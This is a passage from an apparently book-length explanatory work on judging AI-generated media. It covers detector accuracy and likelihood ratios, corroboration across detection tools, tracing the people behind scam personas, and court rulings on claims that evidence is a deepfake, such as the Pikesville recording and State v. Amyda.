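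The published tests provide enough data to estimate how strongly a flag indicates that an item is AI-generated. Lin and colleagues do not list how many genuine items each product flagged, but the number can be calculated from their other figures.

| Judge and material | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, SLED-1400 photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | 1.8 |
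| People, speech (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2.0 |
| Reality Defender, political images | 94.5% | 12.5% (4 of 32) | 7.6 |
| Hive Moderation, political videos | 34.0% | 9.4% (3 of 32) | 3.6 |
| D3, compressed videos | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| WaveRep, compressed videos | 11.9% | 0.5% | about 24 |

An untrained person's belief that a clip is fake barely changes the odds that it is. The likelihood ratio was 2.7 in the 2021 listening study, so growing suspicion has made the judgment less informative. Reality Defender is 93.5% accurate, but a flag from it multiplies the odds of a fake by less than eight, and that figure rests on 32 genuine images. WaveRep misses 88% of the fakes, but its flags are the most informative in the table. Their exact value is uncertain because WaveRep's false alarm rate is 0.5%, and a small change in that rate would change the ratio a lot.

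GPT-5.1 is missing from the table because it flagged none of the genuine photographs in SLED-1400, so calculating the strength of its flags would mean dividing by zero. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) calculates that a run of 200 genuine images without a false alarm is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 1.83%. At that rate, GPT-5.1 would be about 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph. Its verdict of "real" would be worth almost nothing, since it gave that verdict to all the genuine photographs and two-thirds of the fakes.

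### Why the detector's score is not the probability

Many detectors return a number between 0 and 1 that shows where the file falls on the detector's own scale. A score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% chance that the file is fake. One of the image detectors in Ali's experiment gave most AI-generated images low scores and genuine photographs even lower ones. At its normal setting, it caught just 7.5% of the generated images. Its scores still separated the two groups fairly well, so a low score from that detector could be a sign that an image is fake.

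A detector can also give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. In the test by Liu, Luan and colleagues, most detectors based on AI models that handle both images and text classified most videos as real, yet gave some genuine videos some of their highest scores for being fake. Anyone who read those scores as probabilities would have considered those genuine videos among the most likely to be fake.

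To turn a score into evidence, an examiner has to find out how often it occurs in known files like the disputed one. Suppose a detector gives the landlord's video a score of 0.95. The examiner runs it on fakes and genuine phone videos that have gone through the same app. If 6% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine videos score near 0.95, the likelihood ratio is only 3.

Some developers calibrate the scores so that about 95% of the files scoring 0.95 in a reference collection are fake. This helps, but the result still depends on the share of fakes in the collection. If half were fake, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. If only 2% of a set of job interviews are fake, an interview with that score would have about a 28% probability of being fake.

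### When a second detector adds little

If two detectors make their errors independently, the investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two flags with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would have a combined ratio of 324, and with a base rate of 2%, the chance that the file is fake would rise to 87%. If the second detector is a copy of the first under another name, its flag adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 27%, as it was after the first flag.

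Most pairs of detectors fall in between. Suppose that both detectors learned from similar collections with few phone videos, and both tend to mistake a camera's focus adjustments for a sign of generation. The second flags 95% of the fakes that the first caught, but also 60% of the genuine files that the first wrongly flagged. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the file is fake by only 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6. The two flags together multiply the odds by about 28, which brings the chance that the file is fake to 37%. An investigator who sees only that two products from different companies agree would not notice that they share a weakness.

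Detection models often produce overlapping results. In *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the outputs of two speech models used in detectors had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Using more models of that kind added almost no new information.

The four models in SLED-1400 come from three different companies, yet all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that independent models with the same average success would all miss only 9.9%. Much of the gap arises because some generators' fakes are hard for every model to detect. Multiplying the four miss rates separately for each generator, and then averaging, gives about 29%. The remaining gap suggests that the models also tend to miss the same fakes from a single generator. An investigator who doesn't know the generator faces both problems, so four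 verdicts of "real" should count for much less than four independent opinions.

A person is a more useful second opinion than another model because people notice different things. Whether a person was right about a picture correlated only weakly with whether a model was right (0.26 to 0.34), compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. Even so, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of images.

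### Abductive corroboration and a case where the tools disagree

Junade Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposes applying abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for a set of observations, to synthetic media. Several detectors would have to support a finding before anyone acted on it. Ali compares this to the rule in Scottish criminal law that a crucial fact needs evidence from two independent sources.

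Ali tested the idea on 2,000 images that X users had identified as made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and 2,000 genuine photographs from Flickr. Ali ran three free detectors, labelled A, B and C, on all 4,000 images.

| Rule for calling an image fake | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector flags it | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two flag it | 69.5% | 1.7% |
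| All three flag it | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring at least two detectors to flag an image removed more than 90% of the false alarms but lost about a quarter of the detections. That trade-off is worthwhile if a false accusation is worse than a missed fake. On a sample of 400 images, Ali added Hive Moderation and a check for OpenAI's watermark. Requiring at least two of the five tools to flag an image caught 91.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine photographs, a likelihood ratio of about 46.

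The experiment used only one generator, and the genuine photographs dated from 2004 to 2014. A detector might have separated old photographs from recent uploads to X without recognising AI generation. Ali also measured how far the detectors overlapped on the fakes, but overlap on genuine photographs matters more to a person accused of forgery. The published counts show some overlap on genuine photographs. Detector A wrongly flagged 336 of the 2,000, and B flagged 110. If their errors were independent, both would have flagged about 18 of the same photographs. Two detectors flagged 33, and at least 32 of those were flagged by both A and B. A single detector with a stricter setting also gives fewer false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from corroboration. Ali leaves that comparison to future work.

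Suppose an employer suspects that a job applicant's profile photograph is AI-generated and runs all five of Ali's tools on it. Detector A flags it, but B, C and Hive do not, and the fifth tool, a watermark check, finds no watermark. Someone who looked only at A's result would take it seriously, because in the sample of 400, A flagged 84.5% of the fakes and 19% of the genuine photographs, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4.

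The other tools did not flag the photograph, which makes it less likely to be fake. A alone flagged 10 of the 200 fakes and, the published counts imply, 34 of the 200 genuine photographs. In this sample, a flag from A alone is therefore evidence that a photograph is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 34, or about 0.3. If the employer began with even odds, the chance that the photograph is fake falls to about 23%.

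Ali's rule of two would clear the applicant, and here the numbers support it. The rule is less helpful if only A and B flag the photograph. The likelihood ratio of 46 is for two or more flags, so it includes the many fakes that three or four tools caught. Exactly two tools flagged 45 fakes and 4 genuine photographs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. With a base rate of 2%, the photograph would still probably be genuine.

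Counting flags is also not quite abduction, because it doesn't involve explaining why the tools disagree. The applicant may have used a beauty filter that makes A flag a real picture, or the picture may come from a generator newer than all five tools, whose output only A can detect. Hive had apparently learned to recognise GPT-Image-2, since it named that generator for most of the images it detected. Its failure to flag a picture would mean much less if the picture came from a generator it hadn't learned to recognise.

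The employer can test these explanations because they predict different results. If the filter caused the flag, A should also flag known genuine photographs edited with the same filter, and the applicant should be able to supply an unfiltered original that passes. If a new generator caused it, A should flag that generator's pictures more often than the other tools do. If A flags the filtered photographs and the new generator's pictures equally often, the employer cannot tell from the flag which explanation is right and will have to check the applicant's identity by other means.

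## Finding out who is behind a persona

An employer who learns that an applicant's photograph is AI-generated still does not know who sent it. Attribution means linking an account, file or persona to the person who controlled it. Investigators usually start with what the victim has, such as a picture, a username or a bank account number. They then ask companies for customer records and try to trace these to a device or a place where they can find a person. Each of these connections could have an innocent explanation.

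| Link | What it supports | Innocent explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same picture under another name | Someone copied the picture | The person pictured is a victim too |
| Same wording or username | One author, or a shared script | Copying or coincidence |
| Name on the account | Someone typed that name at registration | Somebody else typed it |
| IP address at login | Someone used the account through that connection | A relative, a guest or a hijacked router |
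| Files and searches on a device | Someone using the device handled the material | A shared device or remote control |
| Bank account that received the money | The holder's account took part | A recruited mule or a stolen identity |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever holds its key could move the money | The wallet belongs to an exchange with many customers |
| Delivery address or courier | Someone there accepted the parcel | A hired courier who did not know what was inside |

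### Pictures, words and usernames

KSL's *Love or a catfish?* recommends checking dating profiles with a reverse image search, which can find the source of a stolen photograph. Anne found nothing when she ran one on the fake Brad Pitt's generated pictures.

Face search software measures the features of a face and looks for other photographs of the same person. It can find pictures the scammer never used, but it leads to the person pictured, who may be innocent. If the face is generated, the software may return a stranger who looks similar. Platforms can also run these comparisons themselves. According to Engadget's *Meta warns users not to fall for romance scammers posing as celebrities*, Meta said it would bring back facial recognition to deal with celebrity impersonation. This is less useful to people who aren't famous and whose personal photos have been taken.

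Volunteers have built their own archives. Ruth Grover, who founded the Facebook group ScamHaters United in 2014, told Vice that she remembered one man, Victor, from the group's earliest days because his face kept turning up on false profiles. A new profile with Victor's face is probably also using stolen pictures. Investigators cannot tell from the archive how many scammers use his pictures, since scammers can copy from one another.

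An investigator can also search for an unusual sentence from the persona's messages, or for its username on other sites. People reuse usernames for years, and an old forum post may show the same username beside a real name. But anyone can register a username that somebody else uses on another site. Two strangers may also send identical sentences because they work from the same script. The Hong Kong ring, for example, taught its recruits from a manual. Searching for sentences is even less useful when a scammer uses a chat model, which can word the same lie differently for every victim.

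### From an account to the person using it

The sender's name on a message is poor evidence of who wrote it. In a cyberstalking case, the FBI (2024) alleged that Richard Michael Roe used spoofed and fraudulent email accounts and phone numbers to create messages, and that he later claimed the woman he was stalking had sent them. Spoofing makes a message display an address or number that the sender does not control. The real account's sending records can help expose a spoofed message because they should not include it.

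Platforms also keep the IP addresses from which people log in. Investigators give an address and the exact time of the login to the internet provider, which looks up the subscriber. They need the time because providers reassign addresses, and several customers may share one. If the operator used a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another computer, the address belongs to the relay. Otherwise it identifies whoever pays for the connection.

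Fine Day Radio's *Courts Debate Privacy as Police Use Google Searches to Catch Criminals* describes a rape investigation in which police still had much work to do after obtaining an IP address. Google disclosed that someone at that IP address had searched for the victim's address twice in the hours before the attack. This led investigators to the home of John Edward Kurtz, a state prison guard. They watched him, picked up a cigarette he had thrown away, and matched the DNA on it to samples from the victim. He then confessed.

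Online fraud seldom leaves DNA, so investigators look for a device. A phone may contain the persona's account, drafts of its messages and the software that made its face. The examiner must still work out who was using it. If the phone's owner messaged their mother a minute before the persona wrote to the victim, the owner probably wrote both messages. It is harder to rule out that someone controlled the device remotely, as with the laptops in Matthew Knoot's house. For a hijacked account, investigators can check whether a new device logged in shortly before the false messages began.

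### Money, mules and couriers

An operator who uses an invented face still has to collect the money. Banks check their customers' identities, so a receiving account usually comes with a name, an address and a history of transfers. The person named may be a money mule who believes they are helping a fiancé with his business, as did the woman deceived by a fake Keanu Reeves. Prosecutors therefore look for signs that the account holder knew about the fraud.

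The U.S. Department of Justice described such signs in the case of Akpieyi, who received victims' money at his home in Marietta, Georgia. Trial evidence showed that he took it under the alias "Phillip Anderson" and used his company, KGA Autobrokers, to move it between accounts at different banks. A mule who thinks the payments are legitimate has little reason to receive them at home under a false name.

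Investigators often get no further than the intermediary who moved the money. CityBeat reported on a defendant named Moore, whose shell company supposedly traded in jewellery and custom-designed shirts. Federal tax investigators wrote that Moore had used as many as 20 banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The company passed money to romance scammers whom the court documents do not name.

Investigators can get further by persuading a helper to talk. Cory McManus, who investigated a ring linked to Houston, told AARP that the arrest of two "strikers", the ring's name for its recruited helpers, produced leads to the man they worked for, Wisdom Onyobeno. McManus's team sent out more than 120 subpoenas, largely for bank records, because the scammers kept each account open only briefly. A helper facing prison has a reason to blame somebody else, so investigators need records like these to support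 the helper's account.

Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than many people assume, because the blockchain, a public ledger, lists every transfer. However, it identifies the parties only by wallet address, a long string of characters. An investigator starts with the address the victim paid and follows the coins until they reach an exchange that checks its customers' identities, then asks the exchange who made the deposit. Tracing the coins past the exchange is usually pointless, because exchanges pool their customers' money and the next withdrawal may belong to a different customer. Scammers can also send coins through a mixer, which pools many people's coins so that outsiders cannot tell whose are whose.

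A victim may not find anyone willing to trace the person behind a persona. Experts told The Daily Beast that federal agencies may turn away cases with six-figure losses as too small and refer the victims to local police, who often lack the training and tools.

Somebody has to collect or receive cash, gift cards and parcels, and police can watch a delivery. The person who collects a parcel may be a driver hired that morning, but the driver can still tell police who placed the order and where the parcel was to go next.

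### Requests to other countries

An American subpoena does not bind a telephone company in Lagos, so prosecutors normally send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty to the Nigerian government, which obtains the records under its own law. This can take months, and the company may have deleted its logs by then. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Ghana and Nigeria have all joined, requires each member to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. Foreign investigators can use it to have data preserved while the formal request is processed.

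Governments must then agree to hand over the suspect, as Ghana did with Frederick Kumi. Such cases do reach court. Four Nigerian citizens were sentenced for international romance scams after an investigation that the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) credited to the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service. A prosecutor could use the IP address that Mariana van Zeller's hacker obtained for the false Bon Jovi to work out which government to ask, but not to learn the suspect's name.

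### The Pikesville recording

The case of Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, is unusually well documented, from his first denial to the sentencing. In mid-January 2024 (some summaries say December 2023), a recording began to circulate on social media in which a voice like his insulted Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. Detectives interviewed Eiswert the day it spread. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that he denied making the remarks, told detectives he believed someone had used AI, and said he suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director.

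Darien had a motive, since Eiswert had discussed not renewing Darien's contract and had begun investigating a payment of about $1,900 that Darien authorised to his roommate. But motive alone did not identify him. Price (2024) reported that a physical education teacher told police she was also having professional difficulties with Eiswert and was leaving the school. She had also sent the recording to a student and to the media.

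A witness supported Eiswert before any laboratory did. The speaker on the recording seems to be talking to someone called Kathy, and many listeners took this to be the vice principal, Kathy Albert. Albert told police that the conversation had never happened. She was in a position to know, but her word was not conclusive, because she worked for Eiswert and the speaker could have meant another Kathy.

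Detectives then traced the email. Darien and two teachers had received the recording at about 10 p.m. on January 16, from an address that Darien said he did not recognise, and it was on social media about half an hour later. Receiving the message made Darien look like a bystander. Over two months, detectives subpoenaed records from Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. They traced an IP address to Darien's grandmother and found that the recovery telephone number for the Google account was his. Anyone in the grandmother's house might have used her connection, but the telephone number linked the account to Darien himself and made his denial hard to believe. Good Morning America reported that one of the teachers had also withheld what she knew of his involvement when detectives first spoke to her.

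The school system's network logs were weaker evidence. They recorded Darien using OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on two days in December and again on January 15. He might have used a chat model to write the script, but many school staff use one for innocent reasons, and the logs did not show him cloning a voice.

Two forensic experts examined the recording for the police. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI generation and concluded that someone had later added background noise to make it more realistic. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Other experts had told The Baltimore Banner in March that the evidence of AI was overwhelming, though they could not be completely sure. One sign they cited was an unusually clean background, which is hard to reconcile with Grigoras's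 finding of added noise. None of the experts accepted the recording as a genuine conversation.

Police arrested Darien in April 2024 as he was boarding a flight to Houston. The best evidence that he had made the recording, rather than just sent it, was on his phone, which investigators needed nine months to unlock. He had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website, paid for a subscription, and then uploaded a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert, made in the principal's office in 2023. Investigators also found that he had uploaded a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account. Someone who borrowed the phone could have typed the search, but is unlikely to have had the office recording.

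In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, meaning that he accepted that prosecutors could prove the charge but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, where the maximum was six. Prosecutors dropped the charges of stalking, theft and retaliating against a witness, KVIA reported. No jury ever tested the evidence. (In November 2026 a federal judge gave Darien 20 years for sexually exploiting boys, a separate case reported in WBFF's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).)

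Eiswert had to leave Pikesville and received threats at home. He now runs a middle school. He settled his lawsuit against the school system and Darien, and the terms do not appear in the court records, according to The Baltimore Banner.

### The false San Francisco 49er

In August 2026 federal prosecutors charged Daejon Love, 35, with wire fraud and conspiracy. They accuse him of taking money from women he met mostly through dating apps, often by posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Taylor Chan, 18, allegedly posed as his financial adviser. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged With Defrauding Over Two Dozen* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint and does not mention AI.

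Love met victims in person and had romantic relationships with many of them. He and Chan also showed women false investment gains on three-way FaceTime calls, in which Love apparently used his own face. Love created fictitious bank balances with phone apps and sent victims screenshots of messages in which Chan urged him to invest. According to the office, financial records show that the two men received about $1.3 million, and investigators have identified 26 victims.

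In *The Romance Scam That Fooled Google and AI*, Collier (2026) nevertheless uses the case as an example of AI as a new weapon for romance scammers. Prosecutors have announced nothing that supports calling Love a deepfake persona, though the complaint may contain details that the summary leaves out.

Eagle San Antonio's *Man posing as 49ers player accused of defrauding dozens of women* relays a report that Love falsely claimed to be a wide receiver for the 49ers, which anyone could have checked against the team's published roster. He sometimes used his real name, and also called himself Jon, Jordan and Avril Lyto Love. Attribution is simpler than in most online fraud because the women met him and can identify him.

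Prosecutors will have to prove more about what each man did. The office says the scheme began in February 2022 and that both men were involved from then, when Chan would have been 13 or 14. He may well have joined later. Both men appeared in court on August 27 and are presumed innocent.

### People whose pictures scammers steal

For years, scammers have been stealing photographs of Hunter Bigham, who sells furniture for a manufacturer and lives with his husband in Tupelo, Mississippi. In an Associated Press investigation that Frontline carried in November 2026, Kristen Gelineau found 177 Facebook accounts with his pictures under a single name, Henry Clerk or Clark. Scammers have also presented him as a widowed petroleum geologist in Houston and a Spanish secret agent called John. They often say he works on an oil rig, which gives them an excuse for never meeting in person.

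Once they realise the deception, many victims search for the man in the photographs and find Bigham. He says that as many as 15 contacted him in a day at the peak. By his count, their losses come to about $1.4 million, but the full amount is probably higher because his total covers only people who found him and told him what they had lost. Some are sure he is the swindler. One man said he knew where Bigham lived and vowed to destroy his son's career.

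These victims have correctly identified Bigham's face but have assumed that he also wrote the messages. The accounts' login records could be used to test that assumption, but only the platforms have them. Bigham says the platforms have mostly refused his requests to remove the profiles, and his complaints to the FBI have produced no results. People have suggested that he take himself off the internet, but that would not remove the copies already in circulation. Bigham, who struggled for years to live openly as a gay man, also finds the idea of erasing himself unbearable.

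One evening in Palm Springs, a woman saw a man on the pavement and screamed, "I TOLD her you weren't real!" Her friend had fallen in love with a profile that used his pictures, and the woman had been trying to persuade her that it was false. She was right about the profile, but had wrongly assumed that the man in the pictures didn't exist.

### Proving that a real person is real

Bigham only had to stand there to prove that he existed, but a person accused of being synthetic usually has to prove more. Suppose Inês, a translator in Porto, has worked for a London client for two years without meeting him. He refuses to pay her last invoice and says that "Inês" is a generated face used by an unknown person who runs translation software. She needs to show that Inês exists, that she is Inês, and that she controlled the account that delivered the work.

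**Identity documents.** A passport is evidence that a government linked a name and date of birth to a face. Most modern passports also store the portrait on a chip, signed by the issuing state, so an official with a chip reader can detect a substituted photo. An emailed scan is much weaker evidence, as employers who hired North Korean workers discovered. A passport also doesn't confirm a person's biography. Darien was a real man using his real name, but Segelbaum and Griffin report that a newspaper investigation found at least 29 false claims on his job applications, including degrees he never earned.

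If Inês's identity is disputed, records made before the dispute, such as a university's register from 2014 or an old employer's payroll, are valuable because nobody made them with the dispute in mind and she cannot change them. Dates on her own files are weaker evidence because she could rewrite them, and an old social media account is weaker because people sell them. Even a matching record could belong to someone whose name she has borrowed, so somebody still has to connect it to her.

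**Independent witnesses.** A former teacher or landlord can make that connection if they knew Inês face to face before the dispute and have no stake in it. They should meet her again in person before vouching for her. Colleagues who have seen her only on video add much less, however many there are, because the same face swap could have fooled them all.

**Appearance in person.** If Inês visits a solicitor with her passport, the solicitor can see that she exists and compare her face with the portrait. She could still be a hired stand-in, so the solicitor can ask her to log in to the account, find an old draft and translate a new page without help. Someone might have given her the password, so records of logins from her home over the two years would be better evidence, as would earlier payments into a bank account in her name.

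A remote hearing provides much less evidence of identity than an in-person one. The judge sees a face on a screen, which is what the client says is false. If Inês holds her passport up to the webcam, the document and the face are in the same video feed, and an operator who controls the feed could alter both. A live operator can also answer questions about her work from notes or with help from someone off camera. A weak connection may count against her even if she is honest.

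The court can reduce the problem by having an official it trusts in the room with Inês. If the law of both countries allows it, she could testify from a Portuguese court or a British consulate, where the official would inspect her passport and stay until she has finished. If the picture flickers, the judge can ask the official to confirm who is testifying.

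## When a party says that genuine evidence is fake

Inês had to prove that she was real, but court disputes are more often about whether a recording is genuine, and the person who calls it fake may have a lot to lose if it is. A party raises the deepfake defence when it claims that AI made or altered the evidence against it. Judges cannot reject this claim out of hand, because it is sometimes true. Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal, correctly said much the same about the recording of his supposed remarks.

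### The argument, step by step

A party who calls a genuine recording fake usually argues that convincing fakes exist, that the recording could be one, and that the judge should therefore exclude it or the jury should disbelieve it.

Convincing fakes exist whether or not a particular recording is genuine, so their existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can affect only the starting odds that the recording is fake. Fifteen years ago, a judge could ignore the chance that software had generated a voice message. That chance is now worth considering, though more for a ten-second message from an unknown number than for an hour of consistent footage from three cameras.

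The defence usually fails at the next step, because almost any file could be fake. A defendant who can say only that voice-cloning websites exist gives the judge no reason to doubt this recording more than any other. The claim is more useful if the person making it can identify who could have made the fake, from what material and why. Eiswert named a man with a motive, and police later found that he had a private recording of Eiswert's voice and a subscription to a cloning website.

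A party who says a recording is fake may ask the judge to exclude it and the jury to disbelieve it, but these requests need different support. To have the recording excluded under the sufficiency standard, the party must show that no reasonable jury could find it genuine. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant need not prove anything. If the whole case rests on one video, a juror who sees a one in five chance that it is fake should probably acquit. Doubts that are too weak to exclude a recording can therefore still make a good closing argument, as long as they come from the evidence in the case.

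### State v. Amyda

The Iowa Supreme Court considered a claim that video evidence was a deepfake in *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's digital history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

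Amyda argued that the State could not authenticate the video without a witness who had seen the events or could explain how someone recorded them. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which generally requires a party to prove what a recording contains by producing the original. Iowa's Rule 5.1003 allows a duplicate instead, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The defence said that modern AI fakes raised that question. The trial judge admitted the video, the jury convicted Amyda, and the Iowa Court of Appeals affirmed.

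The Supreme Court also affirmed, in a unanimous opinion by Justice Mansfield. The court held that circumstantial evidence, including a recording's distinctive characteristics, is enough to authenticate the recording. The woman's detailed testimony would allow a jury to find that the video depicted what the State said it did. On the copy, the court noted that Amyda's lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The justices acknowledged that AI fabrication is a growing risk, but held that speculation about it does not raise a genuine question.

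The State had to authenticate the video before Amyda had to show anything, and it did so through the woman's testimony. Only the rule on copies required the defence to raise a real doubt. *Amyda* therefore doesn't create a presumption that videos are genuine. If an unknown sender had supplied the file and nobody could recognise anything in it, the State would still have lacked a foundation.

The woman was asleep, so she could not testify from memory that the abuse happened, and a forger with pictures of her room and of Amyda's hand could have reproduced most of what she recognised. But few people could have known what her bedroom, body and night clothes looked like, as the forger would have needed to. The defence apparently suggested no one who knew this and had a reason to frame Amyda.

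Original recordings are often missing for mundane reasons. In *State v. Manning*, a 2025 Iowa case, the disputed video was a police officer's body camera recording of surveillance footage from a QuikTrip shop. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the State explained that the shop had given the detective the wrong time stamps and that the detective noticed too late to get the right footage.

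### The New York videos

Eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court voted 4–3 in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* to exclude videos that in some ways had more evidence to support them. Wilson (2026) wrote for the majority.

In a child-protection case, the Family Court in Erie County relied entirely on three videos to find that a mother had failed to protect her daughter. The videos had time stamps from 2019 and appeared to show the mother's live-in boyfriend sexually abusing the girl, then 14, in their living room. They came from the computer of a man identified as B.W., whom the FBI was investigating over child sexual abuse images. B.W. told an agent that he had hacked into the family's security camera and saved some of what he saw. He never testified. The daughter denied the abuse when investigators interviewed her at 17, but the judge watched the interview and thought she was too frightened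 to be honest.

The county relied on two witnesses. The FBI agent, Martin Baranski, described finding the files. A state police investigator said that the living room matched the one in the videos, and identified the two people in them. The mother had also identified both people when police showed her stills.

Wilson held that this was not enough under *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a video of a shop robbery. *Patterson* allows a party to authenticate a video through someone who saw the events, someone who ran the equipment, or other testimony that the video accurately represents what was filmed. The shop's owner there had given police the tape within two weeks, and an officer confirmed that it matched the shop's layout, but the court still found this inadequate to authenticate the tape. In the Erie County case, about two and a half years had passed. The source was a criminal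 suspect who had chosen which excerpts to keep, and nobody knew what he had left out.

Baranski's testimony did not fill the gap. He told the county's lawyer that he had noticed nothing suggesting the footage had been altered, but the lawyer did not ask whether he had looked for alterations or knew how to find them. Wilson added that because of deepfakes, a room that matches the one in the footage is weaker evidence than it used to be, since forgers usually start with genuine pictures of places and people.

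Judges Troutman and Singas wrote dissents. At the hearing, lawyers for the mother and the boyfriend had complained about the chain of custody and possible alteration, but nobody had used the word "deepfake". The mother did not argue that someone had fabricated the abuse until the appeal. Police had found objects in the boyfriend's locked bedroom that resembled those in the videos, and the room had no camera. In one video the boyfriend asked the girl about a recent injection, and the county proved that she had received two vaccinations shortly before the date on the file. Singas also argued that nobody could have fabricated such scenes in 2022, when police recovered the videos. Wilson replied that deepfake tools had been widely available since 2017, and that the county had to prove authenticity regardless of what the tools could do.

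Singas's argument about technology is more persuasive. The tools of that period mostly replaced faces in existing footage, so a forger would first have needed a video of other people committing the same acts in a convincing copy of that living room. But Wilson has a point about the agent's testimony. A court can learn very little from an answer of "no" to one general question, and a few more questions would have shown whether Baranski was qualified to say more. The majority expressly left open the possibility that he or B.W. could have authenticated the videos.

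The opinion is weakest on the surrounding evidence. Wilson accepted that circumstantial evidence can be relevant to authentication but did not explain what kind would have been enough, and did not discuss the injection. That leaves lower courts with little guidance when the only witnesses to a recorded crime are the offender and a child. Nobody can examine these videos again because the Family Court ordered their destruction in August 2024, a month after the mother sought permission to appeal.

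Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, the retired judge Dollinger (2026) writes that it appears to set a new rule. Defence lawyers called it a "clarion call" for verification (Daley, 2026, *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards*). Wilson presented it as an ordinary application of *Patterson*. The *Patterson* test is old, but a New York court might well have excluded the Iowa video under it, since Amyda's accuser had neither seen the events nor run the camera.

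A strict rule can also hurt defendants. Singas gives the example of a man whose alibi depends on a video. If the prosecution suggests that the video is a deepfake, he may have to pay an expert or give up his right to silence and authenticate it himself. Troutman cites a 2020 estimate that only a handful of people were qualified to give expert evidence on deepfake videos, and doubts that child-protection agencies could afford to hire one.

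### Missing footage in United States v. Belt

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit decided *United States v. Belt* in May 2026. The dispute was about gaps in video footage and whether a neighbour might have deleted part of it. Nobody claimed that AI had made or altered the video.

A jury had convicted Bailey Belt and his mother, Theodora, of assaulting and murdering Elijah Morrison on a South Dakota reservation. Sybil Lone Eagle, who lived two houses away, had a security camera facing the scene. An FBI agent downloaded the footage from an app on her phone later that day. The footage consisted of separate clips, with gaps of under half a minute to more than 22 minutes between them. One gap of almost five minutes followed the last clip of the assault. The car was gone by the next clip, and no clip showed it running Morrison over.

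Lone Eagle had died before the trial, so she could not explain the gaps. The Belts suggested that Morrison's sister, Sara, had driven the car. Bailey Belt argued that Lone Eagle, who was Sara's aunt, might have deleted footage to protect her.

In *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, Grasz (2026) wrote for the two judges who upheld the convictions. The clips matched other evidence about the car, the voices, the shouting, a fire behind the house, the arrival of a police officer and the time of night. The footage also had gaps when nothing was happening, which made selective deletion unlikely. The trial judge had told jurors to decide how much the gaps affected the footage's weight, and had let the defence argue that jurors should not rely on it. Grasz wrote that in the Eighth Circuit, gaps in a recording affect its weight, not its admissibility.

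Judge Kelly dissented and would have ordered a new trial. No witness knew the make of the camera, the name of the app, whether movement triggered the recording, or whether a user could delete clips. The earlier cases on gaps mostly concerned inaudible stretches of a complete recording, but here footage was missing. Lone Eagle had the opportunity to delete it and a possible reason to do so. Kelly pointed out that state courts normally expect some evidence of how an automatic camera works.

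Other evidence agrees with the surviving clips and strongly supports them, but it does not show what happened during the gaps. Testimony about the camera might have shown this. A motion-activated camera would explain gaps when nothing was moving, but it would be harder to explain why it missed a moving car unless it also paused between clips. Investigators could not test another camera of the same model because they had not recorded the model.

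In *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, AI came up only when the full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, so a lawyer who cites *Belt* as a ruling on deepfakes is misreading it. The order of July 14, 2026, includes a statement by a judge who wanted a rehearing. The judge is evidently Erickson, because only Erickson and Kelly voted for a rehearing and the writer adopts the reasons in Kelly's dissent from the panel's opinion. Erickson listed the same unanswered questions about the camera, then added that advances in AI video mean courts "should be more stringent in considering foundation". The questions about the camera are good ones, but they don't depend on AI, since a person can delete a clip with a tap on a phone.

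### Earlier attempts at the defence

Most courts that have heard a general claim that evidence is fake have given it little weight. Singas collected several examples in the New York dissent. Maryland's highest court held in *Mooney v. State* (2024) that a party offering a video as evidence need not rule out every possibility that it is inauthentic. The Eighth Circuit held in *United States v. Schram* (2025) that prosecutors did not have to disprove a speculative claim that the children in abuse images were computer-generated. Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the federal rules committee as its reporter, wrote that the claim "it might be a deepfake" has to be "a nonevent".

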